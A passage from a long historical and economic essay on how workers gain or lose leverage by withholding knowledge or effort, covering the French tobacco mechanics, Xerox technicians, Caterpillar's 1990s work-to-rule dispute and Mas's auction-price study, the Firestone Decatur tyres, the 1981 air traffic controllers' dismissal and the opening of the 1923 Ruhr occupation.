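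In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the English edition, Crozier criticises researchers who explained behaviour at work mainly by feelings. He thought members of an organisation also act as independent players, each with a strategy. In his account, the mechanics' aggressiveness was partly tactical, since it held the group together and discouraged anyone from making a separate deal.

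Controlling an uncertainty may not be enough to give people power if others can manage without them. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) argue in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* that a department has power over others when it copes with uncertainty for them, its work is central, and they would find it hard to replace.

The mechanics clearly met the first condition. Supervisors faced the same breakdowns but gained no power from them because they could not fix them. Hickson and colleagues count preventing and predicting trouble as coping, as well as dealing with it afterwards, so a mechanic who prevented every breakdown would still have power as long as others could not do the same. He would lose that power if he wrote down a procedure that anyone could follow.

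In their theory, work is central if it affects many other departments and if interrupting it quickly harms the organisation's output. The mechanics' work was central in the workshops, where a stopped machine soon affected its operators. It was less central to the French state, because the monopoly's production costs were small compared with its revenue, which depended mainly on taxes. The state could therefore tolerate idle machines that a competitive firm might not have survived. Slow repairs did much of their harm to the operators, who were themselves subordinates.

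The third condition held partly because of secrecy and partly because of the personnel rules. Mechanics could have stood in for one another, but nobody outside the group could have, and managers could not dismiss them or freely recruit others. If the monopoly had been able to hire experienced mechanics from other industries, the new hires could eventually have worked out the settings even without documents, so secrecy would only have delayed replacement.

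Clegg argued in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* that the theory was still open to the charge of neglecting how power works in organisations. The tobacco factories illustrate the problem, since the seniority code that made breakdowns so disruptive for operators itself resulted from long struggles some fifty years earlier. The evidence for the three conditions is also mixed. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory that gave a separate role to control over what others depend on.

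### Photocopier technicians who shared what they knew

Instructions can be missing or useless even when no one is hiding knowledge. The anthropologist Julian Orr followed Xerox photocopier technicians in the 1980s and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). The company gave them manuals with step-by-step instructions for finding a fault, so that technicians would not need a deep understanding of the machine. The manuals failed when a machine had a fault that their writers had not foreseen, or when its error codes pointed to the wrong part.

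The technicians then relied on one another. They met for breakfast or lunch and told stories about difficult repairs. In one case, a technician and a more experienced specialist faced a machine with misleading error codes. They compared the problem with failures they had seen or heard about and ran tests until they could explain the fault. The story later helped other technicians. A technician who told a good story gained a reputation among his colleagues, and helping them did not lose him any customers.

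Like Xerox's technicians, the French mechanics taught one another and helped with hard jobs. But the mechanics actively kept their knowledge from outsiders, whereas Xerox did not have much of what its technicians knew because it had not recognised how they learned. In both cases, the company's documents lacked the knowledge it needed, so a manager who looked only at the documents could not have told whether the workers were resisting.

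Xerox could get more of this knowledge by making it easier to share. In the 1990s its researchers developed Eureka, a database of repair tips first tested with technicians in France. Technicians submitted tips, experienced colleagues checked them, and each tip carried its author's name. The tobacco mechanics would probably have contributed little to such a database, because they had much to lose if others learned to do repairs. Xerox technicians might also have stopped contributing if they had thought the company would use their tips to replace them. Some employees who document their work for AI agents now have this fear.

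### What management could have done

The monopoly's technical engineers already dealt with outside firms for some work. It could have brought in contractors to repair the production machines too, but they would have had to work out the settings for themselves. The unions, to which three quarters of production workers belonged, would probably have resisted, even though many of those workers resented the mechanics.

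New machines would have made many of the old settings worthless, just as resettlement made the Ethiopian farmers' knowledge of their plots worthless, but the basic production technique had hardly changed in more than thirty years. Crozier thought full automation already looked possible, but he found no serious plan for it. The factories were too small to justify expensive equipment, and the monopoly did not try to merge them because it feared opposition from staff and local politicians. New machines would also have helped management only temporarily if it had let the mechanics become the only people who understood them.

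Management could have ordered the mechanics to write down their settings but would have had trouble checking what they wrote, because a mechanic could have recorded a correct setting without explaining when to change it. The best test would have been to give the instructions to a competent outsider and see whether he could repair the machine. The technical engineer might have organised this, but most factories had only one, and he was already overworked.

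Teaching operators to make simple adjustments would have reduced their dependence on the mechanics more directly. Japanese manufacturers did this from the 1970s under the name total productive maintenance, in which operators clean, inspect and adjust their own machines. Management could also have offered the mechanics something they wanted in return. It offered them posts as supervisors, which had little appeal for them. They wanted to compete for junior engineering posts, but the monopoly's rigid career system did not allow it.

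Crozier recorded that in 1961 the authorities decided to end the rule reserving senior engineering posts for graduates of the École Polytechnique, an elite state engineering school, and reformed the monopoly's legal status. Seita lost much of its monopoly in 1976, and the state privatised it in 1995. Its successors closed the remaining factories, and the last cigarette factory in mainland France, at Riom, shut in 2017. Nobody seems to have recorded whether the mechanics had lost control over repairs by then.

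## Working to rule at Caterpillar, 1992 to 1998

In the 1990s, workers at Caterpillar, an American manufacturer of bulldozers and other construction machines, followed the company's instructions exactly and stopped doing the many useful things that the instructions left out. This was almost the opposite of what the French tobacco mechanics did, who kept their power by making the maintenance instructions disappear. Many of the machines the Caterpillar workers built were later sold at auction, so an economist could compare their prices with those of similar machines from the company's foreign factories.

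### How exact obedience slows work

Workers normally make up for gaps and contradictions in the written rules, and when they work to rule, they stop. For example, an assembler's instructions might tell her to tighten each bolt to a set torque and report any faults at the end of her shift. If a box of bolts has rough threads, her wrench reaches the set torque before the bolts are tight. Normally she would feel the difference, fetch another box and warn the next shift. If she works to rule, she tightens every bolt to the set torque and reports the problem eight hours later, when dozens of machines have loose bolts. If one rule forbids her to let a doubtful joint through and another forbids her to stop the line, she can ask her supervisor which to follow and wait for an answer.

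Her employer would find it hard to discipline her, because she has broken no rule. He could order her to use her judgment, but he could not say in advance what that would require or easily prove that she had noticed the rough threads. *Working to Rule*, an explanation of the tactic by the IWW, a radical union, adds that managers often know about the usual shortcuts and tacitly accept them to meet their quotas. A manager who punished someone for giving up a forbidden shortcut would have to admit that he had relied on it.

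The Paris taxi drivers used the same tactic when they stopped traffic by obeying the whole traffic code. Scott writes in *Two Cheers for Anarchism* that they did this when fees or new regulations angered them, and that the French call it a *grève de zèle*, or strike of zeal. It works because traffic in Paris normally depends on drivers knowing which regulations they can sensibly disregard. The taxi drivers have to act together, since a single law-abiding taxi would mostly annoy the drivers behind it. The authorities can therefore tell that it is a protest, but each driver can still truthfully say that he is only obeying the law.

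Scott's other example is Caterpillar, where workers had over the years devised quicker ways of doing their jobs than the company's engineers had specified. During the dispute they went back to the engineers' procedures, knowing this would slow the work and lower its quality.

Working to rule also has a weakness that secrecy does not, because management can learn from each failure where a rule is wrong. A patient employer can then correct the rules one by one, at least where the missing knowledge is not tacit.

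### The first strike and the campaign inside the plants

Caterpillar had become much less dependent on its union members before the dispute began. In 1979 it employed 40,500 members of the United Auto Workers (UAW), who made up 45 percent of its workforce. By 1991 it employed 15,100, or 28 percent. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), outside suppliers and new machines could do much of the members' work during a strike.

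The UAW usually negotiated a contract with one manufacturer and then pressed the others to sign the same terms. In October 1991 it reached an agreement with John Deere, Caterpillar's closest American competitor. Caterpillar refused to match those terms. It offered smaller raises, proposed lower pay for some new hires, and would not promise to preserve jobs when workers retired or quit.

In November the union called 2,400 members out on strike, and Caterpillar locked out another 5,650. The Los Angeles Times (1992) wrote in March that discarding such a skilled workforce could be very risky for the company. On 1 April Caterpillar told the strikers that they could lose their jobs to permanent replacements unless they returned within days, a threat that the US government had carried out against air traffic controllers in 1981. The UAW called off the strike on 14 April. Under the deal, the company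 stopped hiring replacements and the strikers went back to work on terms it had imposed the week before, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Caterpillar Strike Ends Without Contract*.

For the next two years the workers had no contract, and the union moved its campaign inside the plants. Its officers described the campaign very differently. Against the Current's *UAW Announces In-Plant Strategy* (1992) quotes the president of a Pennsylvania local who urged members to turn out good parts, with no defects or scrap, because the company would fire them for any reason, and who said that "of course we cannot promote a slowdown". The same article cites a newspaper report that the union's national leaders were promising to snarl production with slowdowns. The local president's statement would have been the same whether he meant it or was protecting his members from dismissal.

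Many workers had grievances beyond pay. One worker, Randy Morrell, recalled hearing throughout the 1980s that workers and the company had to share ideas and benefits, until Caterpillar abandoned the arrangement in 1991. Workers also complained of daily harassment and arbitrary discipline. Complaints to the federal workplace safety agency from Caterpillar's unionised plants more than tripled in 1992 and nearly doubled again in 1993, while complaints from Deere's plants did not noticeably rise. The share of Caterpillar complaints that led to official violations stayed about the same, so the workers do not seem to have been inventing hazards.

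Early signs suggested that the campaign was hurting quality. In an internal memo, the manager of the plant in Aurora, Illinois, called July 1992 the worst month for quality at any plant in the corporation's history. But the company's finances improved. Illinois Issues reported a profit of $681 million for 1993 and a 14 percent rise in sales and revenues.

### The second strike and the settlement

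Some workers also staged short walkouts. The largest described in the press began in November 1993, when Caterpillar suspended a union representative at its plant in Mossville, Illinois. It spread to other plants and involved 13,300 workers, who returned after three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UAW Members End Their Walkout at Caterpillar Plants After 3 Days*.

In June 1994, after new contract talks failed, about 13,000 workers began a second full strike. This time Caterpillar kept its plants running with office staff, new employees, temporary workers and the roughly one third of UAW members who crossed the picket lines. Sales rose 23 percent in 1994 and 11 percent in 1995, and earnings rose faster. The union ended the strike in December 1995. Members voted overwhelmingly against the company's final offer, as *Despite Defeat, CAT Workers* recounts, but had to go back to work.

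Multinational Monitor (1995) argued that the union had surrendered unnecessarily, since most members had stayed on strike. It also noted that UAW leaders would not say whether they planned to resume resistance inside the plants. The dispute lasted another two years. Members rejected one version of a six-year contract, then approved a slightly different one in March 1998. It closely resembled what Caterpillar had been offering all along.

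### What the machines fetched at auction

In *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production* (2007), the economist Alexandre Mas asked whether the machines Caterpillar built during the dispute were worse than its others. He could not observe how carefully they had been assembled, but he reasoned that years of use would reveal faults that factory inspectors had missed, and that buyers would pay less for the machines second-hand.

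Mas collected records of about 48,000 used Caterpillar machines sold at auction between January 1994 and September 2002. A data company had sent agents to the auctions to note each machine's price, serial number and condition. From the serial number, Mas could work out roughly when and in which country Caterpillar had built a machine, but not in which plant. He therefore treated all American-made machines from the dispute years as affected, and compared them with machines from Caterpillar's foreign factories, mostly in Europe and Japan. Unionised plants had about 87 percent of the manufacturing jobs at Caterpillar's older American plants, so most but not all of the affected machines were union-made.

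Mas compared machines of the same model, built in the same year and sold in the same year, because the American and foreign factories made different mixes of machines. He checked how the gap between American and foreign prices changed when the dispute began and ended. American-made machines built in 1990 sold for almost 4 percent more than their foreign counterparts, and those built in 1991 sold for about 2 percent less. American prices mostly stayed low relative to foreign ones until 1997, when they recovered.

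| Outcome for American-made machines from the dispute years | Change relative to foreign-made machines |
|---|---|
| Price at auction | about 5 percent lower |
| Condition, as the agents judged it | worse, by an amount normally worth about 0.6 percent of the price |
| Chance of coming up for auction again | about 30 percent higher |
| List price when new | between 1 and 2 percent lower |

Mas's estimates of the discount ranged from about 3.5 to 6 percent, depending on the years he compared and what else he took into account. The discount disappeared when he used a cruder method that did not compare machines within the same model and year. He attributed this to scarcity, since American output had fallen by about 12 percent relative to foreign output, which would have raised the price of American machines and hidden part of the loss in quality. The agents' judgments of the machines' condition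 support his explanation, because they showed a decline under both methods and scarcity should not affect condition.

Buyers lowered their offers by much more than the agents' ratings justified. They may have found faults that a quick inspection missed, or learned to distrust American machines from those years.

Mas estimated that the affected machines lost at least $400 million worth of expected service. He took 5 percent of an average resale price of $80,000, or $4,000, and multiplied it by the roughly 100,000 machines affected. The version of the study published in 2008 kept this estimate. Mas called it a lower bound because the resale price reflects what the least keen buyer of a used American machine would pay for quality, and most buyers probably valued quality more. Customers bore some of the loss, and Caterpillar bore the rest through lower prices for new machines, though it probably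 did not know at the time how much it was losing.

### What the prices reveal about the workers

The quality of construction machines depends heavily on manual work. Workers painted them by hand, and poor painting would make them rust early. Human welders also did better work than Caterpillar's robots. The auction prices are good evidence that quality fell, but weaker evidence of why, because an under-tightened bolt lowers a machine's value by the same amount whether the assembler was following a bad instruction, had stopped caring or wanted to cause damage.

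Inexperienced replacements cannot explain the whole decline, because machines built between the strikes, when the regular workforce was back in the plants, also sold at a discount. The union's campaign cannot explain all of it either. The discount began with machines built in 1991, most of which must have left the line before the strike that November, and the campaign inside the plants started only in the spring of 1992. Workers had known for months that Caterpillar would take a hard line, so some of them probably became less careful without any instruction from the union. The company was also introducing new machine tools in the early years of the dispute, which may have caused problems.

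Deliberate damage is harder to rule out. Owners sold more of their machines, which fits a general and visible decline in quality better than scattered sabotage. If a few workers had secretly ruined a few machines, buyers would have struggled to tell the good ones from the bad, and Mas's model suggests that owners would then have sold fewer. The sales do not show whether workers withheld their know-how or were simply demoralised. Mas described the result as reduced effort, and the data do not support anything more specific.

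About 23 percent of the machines had engines from other manufacturers. If Caterpillar's own engines had become worse, these machines should have lost less value. They lost about 1 percent, compared with nearly 4 percent for machines with Caterpillar engines, but there were too few machines with other engines to be confident that the difference was real.

### Defective tyres from Decatur

The timing is more precise for a dispute at a tyre factory in Decatur, Illinois, where Caterpillar also had a plant. In August 2000, Bridgestone/Firestone and Ford recalled 14.4 million tyres, many of them made at the factory. The treads could suddenly separate from the steel belts beneath them, and American safety officials linked the tyres under investigation to 271 deaths.

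In January 1994 the company demanded concessions, including a move from 8-hour shifts to 12-hour shifts that alternated between day and night. The workers went on strike that July. By May 1995, when the union offered to return unconditionally, the plant employed 1,048 replacements and 371 regular workers who had crossed the picket line. Returning strikers then worked beside the people who had taken their colleagues' jobs, and the two sides did not settle until December 1996.

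In *Strikes, scabs, and tread separations*, Krueger and Mas (2004) compared failure rates for tyres made in different plants and months. Tyres of one common size made in Decatur during the dispute were about 15 times as likely to lead to a financial claim as tyres from other plants, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products* (2003). The firm had blamed some of the accidents on Ford's vehicle design and recommended tyre pressure, but Decatur tyres from the dispute also did worse in the firm's own controlled tests. Krueger and Mas estimated that the excess defects had caused more than 40 deaths.

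The monthly figures in Krueger and Mas's 2003 working paper, *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, do not fit well with what many people had assumed, that untrained replacements made the bad tyres. Defects were particularly common in early 1994, when the company was demanding concessions and had not yet hired any replacements. They peaked again in late 1995 and early 1996, when many strikers and replacements were working side by side. If inexperience had been the main cause, the worst months should have come during the strike itself.

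The early peak suggests that experienced workers took less care when they thought the company was treating them badly. The later peak is more ambiguous, because returning strikers may have resented their lower pay and declined to help the newcomers, or long shifts may have tired everyone. Quality Magazine's *Firestone Revisited* reports that Firestone acknowledged manufacturing problems at Decatur but denied that the labour dispute was one of the causes. Nobody has shown that workers intended to make dangerous tyres. But workers who withhold care from a product cannot choose who will suffer for it, and at Decatur drivers and their passengers suffered years before the company did.

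Bridgestone's stock market value fell from $16.7 billion to $7.5 billion in the four months after the recall, and its senior managers lost their posts. The closure of the Decatur plant in December 2001 hurt the workers too.

### Police work that New York may not have missed

Some employers may find that they can do without the work their subordinates withhold. In December 2014 a gunman killed two New York police officers in their patrol car. Many officers already felt that the city's political leaders did not support them, and for about seven weeks they sharply reduced what the police call proactive work, such as looking for minor offences. Supporters of this work believe that enforcing minor laws also deters serious crime, which implies that serious crime should have risen when officers cut back.

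Complaints of major crimes such as burglary and serious assault fell during the New York police slowdown and shortly afterwards. In *Evidence that curtailing proactive policing can reduce major crime*, Sullivan and O'Keeffe (2017) concluded that aggressively enforcing minor laws may itself provoke more serious crime. The Los Angeles Times' *In New York, major crime complaints fell when cops took a break* (2017) presented the result as damaging to a theory that many American police departments had adopted.

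Williams (2021) and his co-authors dispute the finding. They put the reported fall at 6 percent compared with the same weeks a year earlier, after allowing for the general trend. They object that one cannot tell from citywide totals whether crime fell where officers had cut back. The number of complaints also depends on how willing people are to report crimes. Mas had earlier found that arrests fell and reported crime rose when New Jersey police lost pay arbitration, so the effect may depend on which work the police stop doing.

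The New York officers withheld mainly effort, though they also used judgment about whom to stop and what to ignore. Whether or not their slowdown affected serious crime, it did not cause the harm that would have given them leverage. A slowdown like this can help the people in charge learn which tasks they do not need. Caterpillar's workers did not have this problem, since the company's customers evidently cared about the quality of its machines, but the company could withstand some loss of quality.

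### What the Caterpillar workers won and lost

Mas calculated that Caterpillar probably gained more from defeating the union than it lost from poorer machines. Paying its workers on Deere's terms would have cost it about $500 million more over the six-year dispute, which is not much above his estimate of the loss in quality. If Caterpillar never went back to Deere's terms, it would save about $1.4 billion in present value, most of it after the dispute ended.

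The company also lost production during the two strikes. Mas put this at about 3,250 machines, or $970 million in revenue at most. Even if all of that had been profit, the cost together with the $400 million would still have been slightly below $1.4 billion. He could not estimate how many customers had switched to other brands for good, and those losses might have changed the result.

Slate's *Caterpillar's Crawl to Control* (1998) reported that the company had given up at least $100 million in profit in 1991 and 1992 to get its way, and that investors treated such losses as a kind of investment. Caterpillar's share price dipped in 1991 but rose steadily from 1994.

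To explain why the union held out so long for so little, Mas suggests thinking of the dispute as a war of attrition, in which each side loses by continuing and neither knows how much the other is losing. A union should hold out for another month if the chance that the company will give in that month, multiplied by the value of a victory, exceeds what the month costs its members. If a victory is worth $100 million and each month costs the members $2 million, they should continue while they think the chance is above 2 percent. Caterpillar's workers knew that they were damaging the company but could not tell by how much, because the faults would show up years later on building sites. They could reasonably hope that the damage was serious enough to make Caterpillar settle. Caterpillar could not see the full damage either, so it felt less pressure to settle than the real losses might have justified.

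The 1998 contract did give the workers an immediate raise of 2 to 4 percent and three later lump-sum payments, and the company took back 160 workers it had fired over the dispute. The company also improved pensions and agreed not to close most of its plants for a time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Caterpillar's prolonged dispute ends* (1998).

In return, the union gave up the Deere terms it had begun the fight to win. Caterpillar could pay new employees as little as 70 percent of the normal rate, use more temporary workers and set more flexible schedules. The union also dropped more than 400 charges of unfair labour practices, which it had been accumulating to put pressure on the company. Feinstein (1998), in *Statement by Fred Feinstein, Acting General Counsel, National Labor Relations Board*, welcomed their withdrawal as part of the settlement. Only 54 percent of those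 voting approved the contract, according to IndustryWeek's *Caterpillar Contract Receives Lukewarm OK*. A labour professor quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1998) compared the outcome to an unconditional surrender.

By then Caterpillar was also reducing its future dependence on these workers. In the previous two years it had announced five new plants, all in states whose laws made it harder for unions to organise.

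## The dismissal of American air traffic controllers in 1981

When Caterpillar threatened in 1992 to replace its strikers permanently, they had reason to take the threat seriously. In 1981 the US government had dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, although a controller typically needed five years or more to qualify fully. Official records of flights and staff show that about three quarters of normal traffic was moving within days, but nine years later the government still had fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike.

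Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. They follow flights on radar, tell pilots by radio when to turn, climb or descend, and hand each flight to a colleague as it leaves their part of the sky, or sector. Hamlin (1985) explains in *Technology as strikebreaker* that pilots can help by looking out in clear weather, but in cloud they depend entirely on the controller. Trainees learned the general rules at an academy in Oklahoma, then spent years at one facility learning to work its sectors, so like Scott's harbour pilots, they acquired much of their skill in one place.

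### Slowdowns from 1968 to 1980

Controllers in the New York area founded the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) in January 1968. That July its president, Michael Rock, announced a campaign called Operation Air Safety. *FAA History Lesson* (2008) quotes the record of the announcement in the official chronology of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed the controllers. Rock said that, to handle more traffic, supervisors were letting aircraft fly closer together than the rules allowed, and that PATCO's members would now "go by the procedures in the manual". They were working to rule, as Caterpillar's assemblers later did, and the FAA could hardly order them to break its own safety rules.

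A small change in spacing can cause long delays at a busy airport. Suppose the manual requires 3 miles between arriving aircraft, but controllers usually allow 2.5. At an approach speed of 150 miles an hour, 60 aircraft can land every hour. If the controllers insist on 3 miles, only 50 can. If the airlines have scheduled 60 arrivals an hour, the queue grows by ten an hour, and after six hours the last aircraft in it will wait 72 minutes to land.

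On 19 July 1968, 1,927 aircraft were late taking off or landing around New York, some by up to three hours, according to the chronology in *FAA History Lesson* (2007). The FAA thought the controllers' slowdown had made the delays worse, but mainly blamed a neglected system that could not cope with the summer traffic. Kraus and Hubbard, in *From Flow Control to Air Traffic Flow Management*, likewise attribute a 30 percent rise in airport delays nationwide that summer to both rising demand and the slowdowns. The controllers' share of the delays is therefore unclear, but they could cause so much trouble only because the airlines had left the system no spare capacity.

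PATCO's next two actions were "sickouts", in which controllers claimed to be ill. In June 1969, 477 took sick leave over three days, and the FAA suspended 80 of them. About 3,000 took part in the second, in March and April 1970, some for the full 17 days. According to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, the agency suspended nearly 1,000 controllers and fired 52. In 1972, with President Nixon seeking labour support for his re-election, the FAA let the 52 reapply and rehired all 46 who did. A federal appeals court reversed the suspensions in February 1981, six months before the strike.

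Slowdowns remained effective. In August 1980 the FAA refused controllers at Chicago's O'Hare airport a tax-free bonus of $7,500 a year. The controllers slowed traffic for one day, which delayed 616 flights by at least half an hour and cost the airlines more than $1 million in wasted fuel, according to the FAA.

### How the FAA prepared

The FAA had meanwhile been learning to limit how many aircraft its controllers had to handle at once, which it called flow control. From January 1969, it kept some flights to New York on the ground at their departure airports whenever it expected delays of more than an hour. It then set up a central office in Washington to watch traffic across the country. Kraus and Hubbard recount that the office's staff worked out their first procedures just in time for the 1970 sickout and used them to manage the disruption.

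By 1978 the FAA was convinced that PATCO would strike when its contract expired in 1981. Langhorne Bond, who then ran the agency, had a contingency plan drawn up. The FAA improved communications between the central office and its other facilities, and from January 1980 it taught flow control to its own staff and to airline staff. In the months before the strike, it also requalified just over a thousand managers who had once been controllers.

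PATCO was preparing too. In April 1980 it sent members advice on picketing, saving money and arranging bail. Hamlin notes that both sides prepared openly for at least two years, so the union had plenty of warning that the government would try to keep flights going.

### The strike and the reduced service

PATCO wanted a 32-hour week and a separate, higher pay scale. Its leaders accepted a much smaller offer in June 1981 but then recommended that members reject it, and the members voted it down by 13,495 to 616. On 3 August about 12,300 of the union's 15,000 members walked out, although federal employees had no right to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return or lose their jobs permanently. About 875 came back, and the FAA fired about 11,400, according to the FAA's *A System in Turmoil*.

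About 4,200 controllers remained, including trainees, down from 16,375, according to the same history. Hamlin gives 5,700 out of more than 17,000, probably because her figure includes support staff. About 3,000 supervisors joined those who had stayed. Many supervisors had handled traffic at busy times before the strike, so they did not have to learn the work from scratch. The armed forces eventually lent about 800 controllers, much as the French army supplied railwaymen in the occupied Ruhr in 1923, but even they needed on-the-job training to meet civilian standards. The FAA also closed 70 quieter control towers and moved their staff elsewhere.

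With about half its former workforce, the FAA could not handle the normal schedule, so on 5 August it ordered airlines to cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports. It kept aircraft on some routes up to 30 miles apart, instead of the usual minimum of five, and held flights on the ground until there was room for them. Medical, presidential and essential military flights had priority. Private flyers fared worst, because the FAA barred aircraft of 12,500 pounds or less from flying on instruments, which they needed to do in poor visibility. It lifted the ban on 17 August after what AIN (2022) calls an avalanche of protests.

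Spreading flights through the day saved more labour than cancelling them. For example, an airport with 60 flights an hour during four peak hours and 20 an hour during the other twelve handles 480 flights a day, but needs enough controllers for 60 an hour. If the same flights are spread evenly over the sixteen hours, it needs only enough controllers for 30 an hour. J. Lynn Helms, who had succeeded Bond, estimated before the strike that the FAA employed 2,000 to 3,000 more controllers than it needed, mainly because it staffed every facility for its peaks. With the peaks gone, one controller could also take over sectors that two or more had shared.

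The remaining staff worked much harder. The FAA put everyone on a 60-hour week through August and postponed their holidays. Controllers who had spent three and a half to four hours of each shift handling traffic now spent at least six. Half as many people, each handling traffic for about 60 percent longer each day, would supply nearly 80 percent of the hours previously spent handling traffic, even without extra shifts.

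Traffic recovered to about that level within two days, reaching 75 percent of normal, according to ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, surveyed the system in August and September. Its *Air Traffic Control System* reports that capacity ranged from 75 to 83 percent of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. The FAA took more than two years to remove its limits on traffic, lifting the last of its special restrictions by the spring of 1984, according to *The Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization (PATCO) Strike* (2012).

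### Ten years of rebuilding

The emergency arrangements could not last, because the military needed its controllers back and the supervisors had their own jobs to do. The FAA began taking applications on 17 August 1981, according to UTA Libraries' *The 1981 PATCO Strike*, and planned to replace the strikers with newly trained controllers by January 1984. It cut the academy course from 17 weeks to 11, but recruits still needed years of practice afterward. If they took the usual five years to qualify fully, the first would not do so until late 1986.

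The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, monitored the rebuilding of the controller workforce. It noted in *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues* (1986) that the FAA's count of controllers included people still at the academy and others doing clerical work. Even by that count, GAO saw little chance that the FAA would reach its goal of 14,480 that year. *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) reported that by July 1987 the FAA had met the 15,000 that Congress required.

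Replacing the dismissed controllers' skill took longer. In September 1990 the FAA had 10,800 fully qualified controllers, about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (April 1991). About 45 percent of trainees were failing, so the FAA would have had to train more than 20,000 people to produce 11,400 controllers. In October 1991, ten years after the strike, the total workforce was still about 700 short of a goal of 18,300, and some of the busiest facilities were well below their prescribed levels, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991).

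The government could have rebuilt faster by taking back the dismissed controllers, who already knew the job. In December 1981 Reagan allowed them to apply for other federal work but kept them out of the FAA. The agency eventually reinstated only 440 through appeals. In 1986 Congress considered a bill to rehire some of the others. The ban lasted until August 1993, according to Airways' *The PATCO Is Decertified*. The ten years therefore measure how long the FAA took to train new people while refusing to rehire thousands who were already trained.

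By 1987, fewer controllers were handling considerably more traffic than in 1981. This partly supports Helms's claim that the FAA had employed more people than it needed, but the agency also relied heavily on overtime. In a 1989 GAO survey, also titled *Aviation Safety*, about 40 percent of controllers reported low morale, and most considered their training inadequate in areas such as emergencies and bad weather.

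The FAA also hoped to depend less on controllers. In January 1982 it published a 20-year plan to modernise its equipment and automate more of the work. But GAO observed in March 1986 that major labour-saving equipment would not be ready for some time. Computers had helped the FAA ration flights during the strike, but people still had to keep the aircraft apart.

### Safety and cost

The NTSB visited 45 facilities in the first two months and interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors. It concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures to keep flights going, and that it could maintain a high level of safety while it rebuilt. Some controllers felt better than before, and one said "the stress walked out on August 3". But Hamlin reports that the NTSB expected long hours to wear controllers down eventually. Supervisors who were handling traffic themselves could no longer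 step in for a controller who was ill or overloaded, and some facilities still had heavy traffic at peak times.

GAO was more worried in March 1986, when traffic had reached record levels. It reported in *Aviation Safety* that, despite repeated FAA assurances, the system was not as safe as it had been before the strike. The two findings are compatible because the FAA had protected safety in 1981 by cutting flights, and by 1986 it had given up most of that margin without regaining all of its experienced staff.

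PATCO's proposals would have cost the government more than $700 million in the first year, compared with about $40 million for the package the union's members rejected. The FAA could therefore spend heavily on recruitment and overtime and still spend less than it would have by meeting the union's demands in full.

Airlines and their passengers bore much of the burden of the reduced service. Airlines lost 17 to 25 percent of some 14,200 daily flights, or roughly 2,400 to 3,500 a day. Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* asked in August 1981 whether airlines that could not make money on reduced schedules would press the government to rehire strikers. The dismissals stood. The union lost its right to represent controllers that October and filed for bankruptcy in July 1982, owing $40 million, most of it to the airlines.

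### Whether the controllers were irreplaceable

PATCO's president in 1981, Robert Poli, had promised that "the skies will be silent" if the government did not give way. His members had some reason to believe him and to think that defiance worked. They had seen what a slowdown could do, and the FAA had rehired the people it fired over the 1970 sickout. Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reports that the FAA also gradually installed automated radar equipment after that sickout.

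The strikers were largely right about how long it takes to train a controller, but the government did not need to replace them all at once, as they had assumed. It needed only enough skilled people to run a service the public would tolerate, and several thousand people outside the strike already had the skills. According to UTA Libraries, PATCO had thought it could win if every member took part, but nearly a fifth stayed at work. Even full participation would not have removed the supervisors, most of whom had once been controllers.

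The government's planning mattered as much as the number of staff it had available. Without flow control, about 8,000 controllers, supervisors and military staff would have had to handle all the morning and evening peak traffic, and the first days might have gone as Poli predicted. The plan was not secret. The aviation writer Rob Mark recalls in Jetwhine (2026) writing before the strike that the government would bring in supervisors and military controllers.

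The controllers might have kept more of their power by continuing to work slowly. The FAA could have used flow control during a slowdown too, cutting traffic to match the controllers' pace, but it would still have had to accept that pace or prove that they could safely work faster. Striking openly let the government identify everyone who refused to work and dismiss them within days.

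## The occupied Ruhr in 1923

In 1923 the French and Belgian armies occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, to collect unpaid war reparations. They needed the railways to move the coal, but when the German railwaymen walked out, the armies had almost nobody who knew how to run the unusually dense network. The American government, by contrast, still had several thousand people who knew the work when its air traffic controllers struck in 1981. For several months the occupiers got very little coal. The resistance still collapsed that September, because the German government was paying for it in money that had become almost worthless.

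### Why France and Belgium went in

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to compensate the Allies for damage done in the First World War, and in 1921 the Allies set the debt at 132 billion gold marks. Germany paid part of it in coal and timber. It suspended cash payments in August 1922 and fell behind on timber that December. In January 1923 it missed its coal deliveries, as it had more than thirty times in the previous three years. The French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, believed the Germans could pay and were stalling. French and Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr on 11 January, without British support.

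France wanted coke for its blast furnaces in Lorraine, reparations in general, and protection against another German attack. Guy Greer, a former coal official of the Allied Reparation Commission, discusses these motives in the Institute of Economics' *The Ruhr-Lorraine Industrial Problem* (1925). He doubts that many French ironmasters had favoured the occupation, because they knew the German coal industry well and would have realised that France had too few people to run the mines and that German engineers and directors were unlikely to take orders from the French army. Poincaré also had political aims. 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016) quotes his prediction that "by March or April Germany will fall to pieces".

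The occupiers meant to supervise the Germans rather than replace them. According to German History in Documents and Images' *A French Soldier Guards a Freight Yard in the Occupied Ruhr Region*, the French commander, General Jean Degoutte, set up a control mission for factories and mines, known as MICUM, on the day of the invasion to maintain the supply of coal and coke. The mission consisted of 72 experts, most of them engineers, for a district that produced 8 million tons of coal a month.

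### What Berlin asked people to refuse

On 13 January the German government suspended deliveries to France and Belgium and forbade railway staff to obey the occupiers, according to an extract by the historian Jacques Néré in Perlego's *Occupation of the Ruhr*. Under this policy, which the government called passive resistance, officials were to refuse cooperation and miners were not to work under French orders. The government did not prescribe particular methods. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Germans defend Ruhr Valley*, it relied on people to use "their own intelligence, their knowledge of the details and facts".

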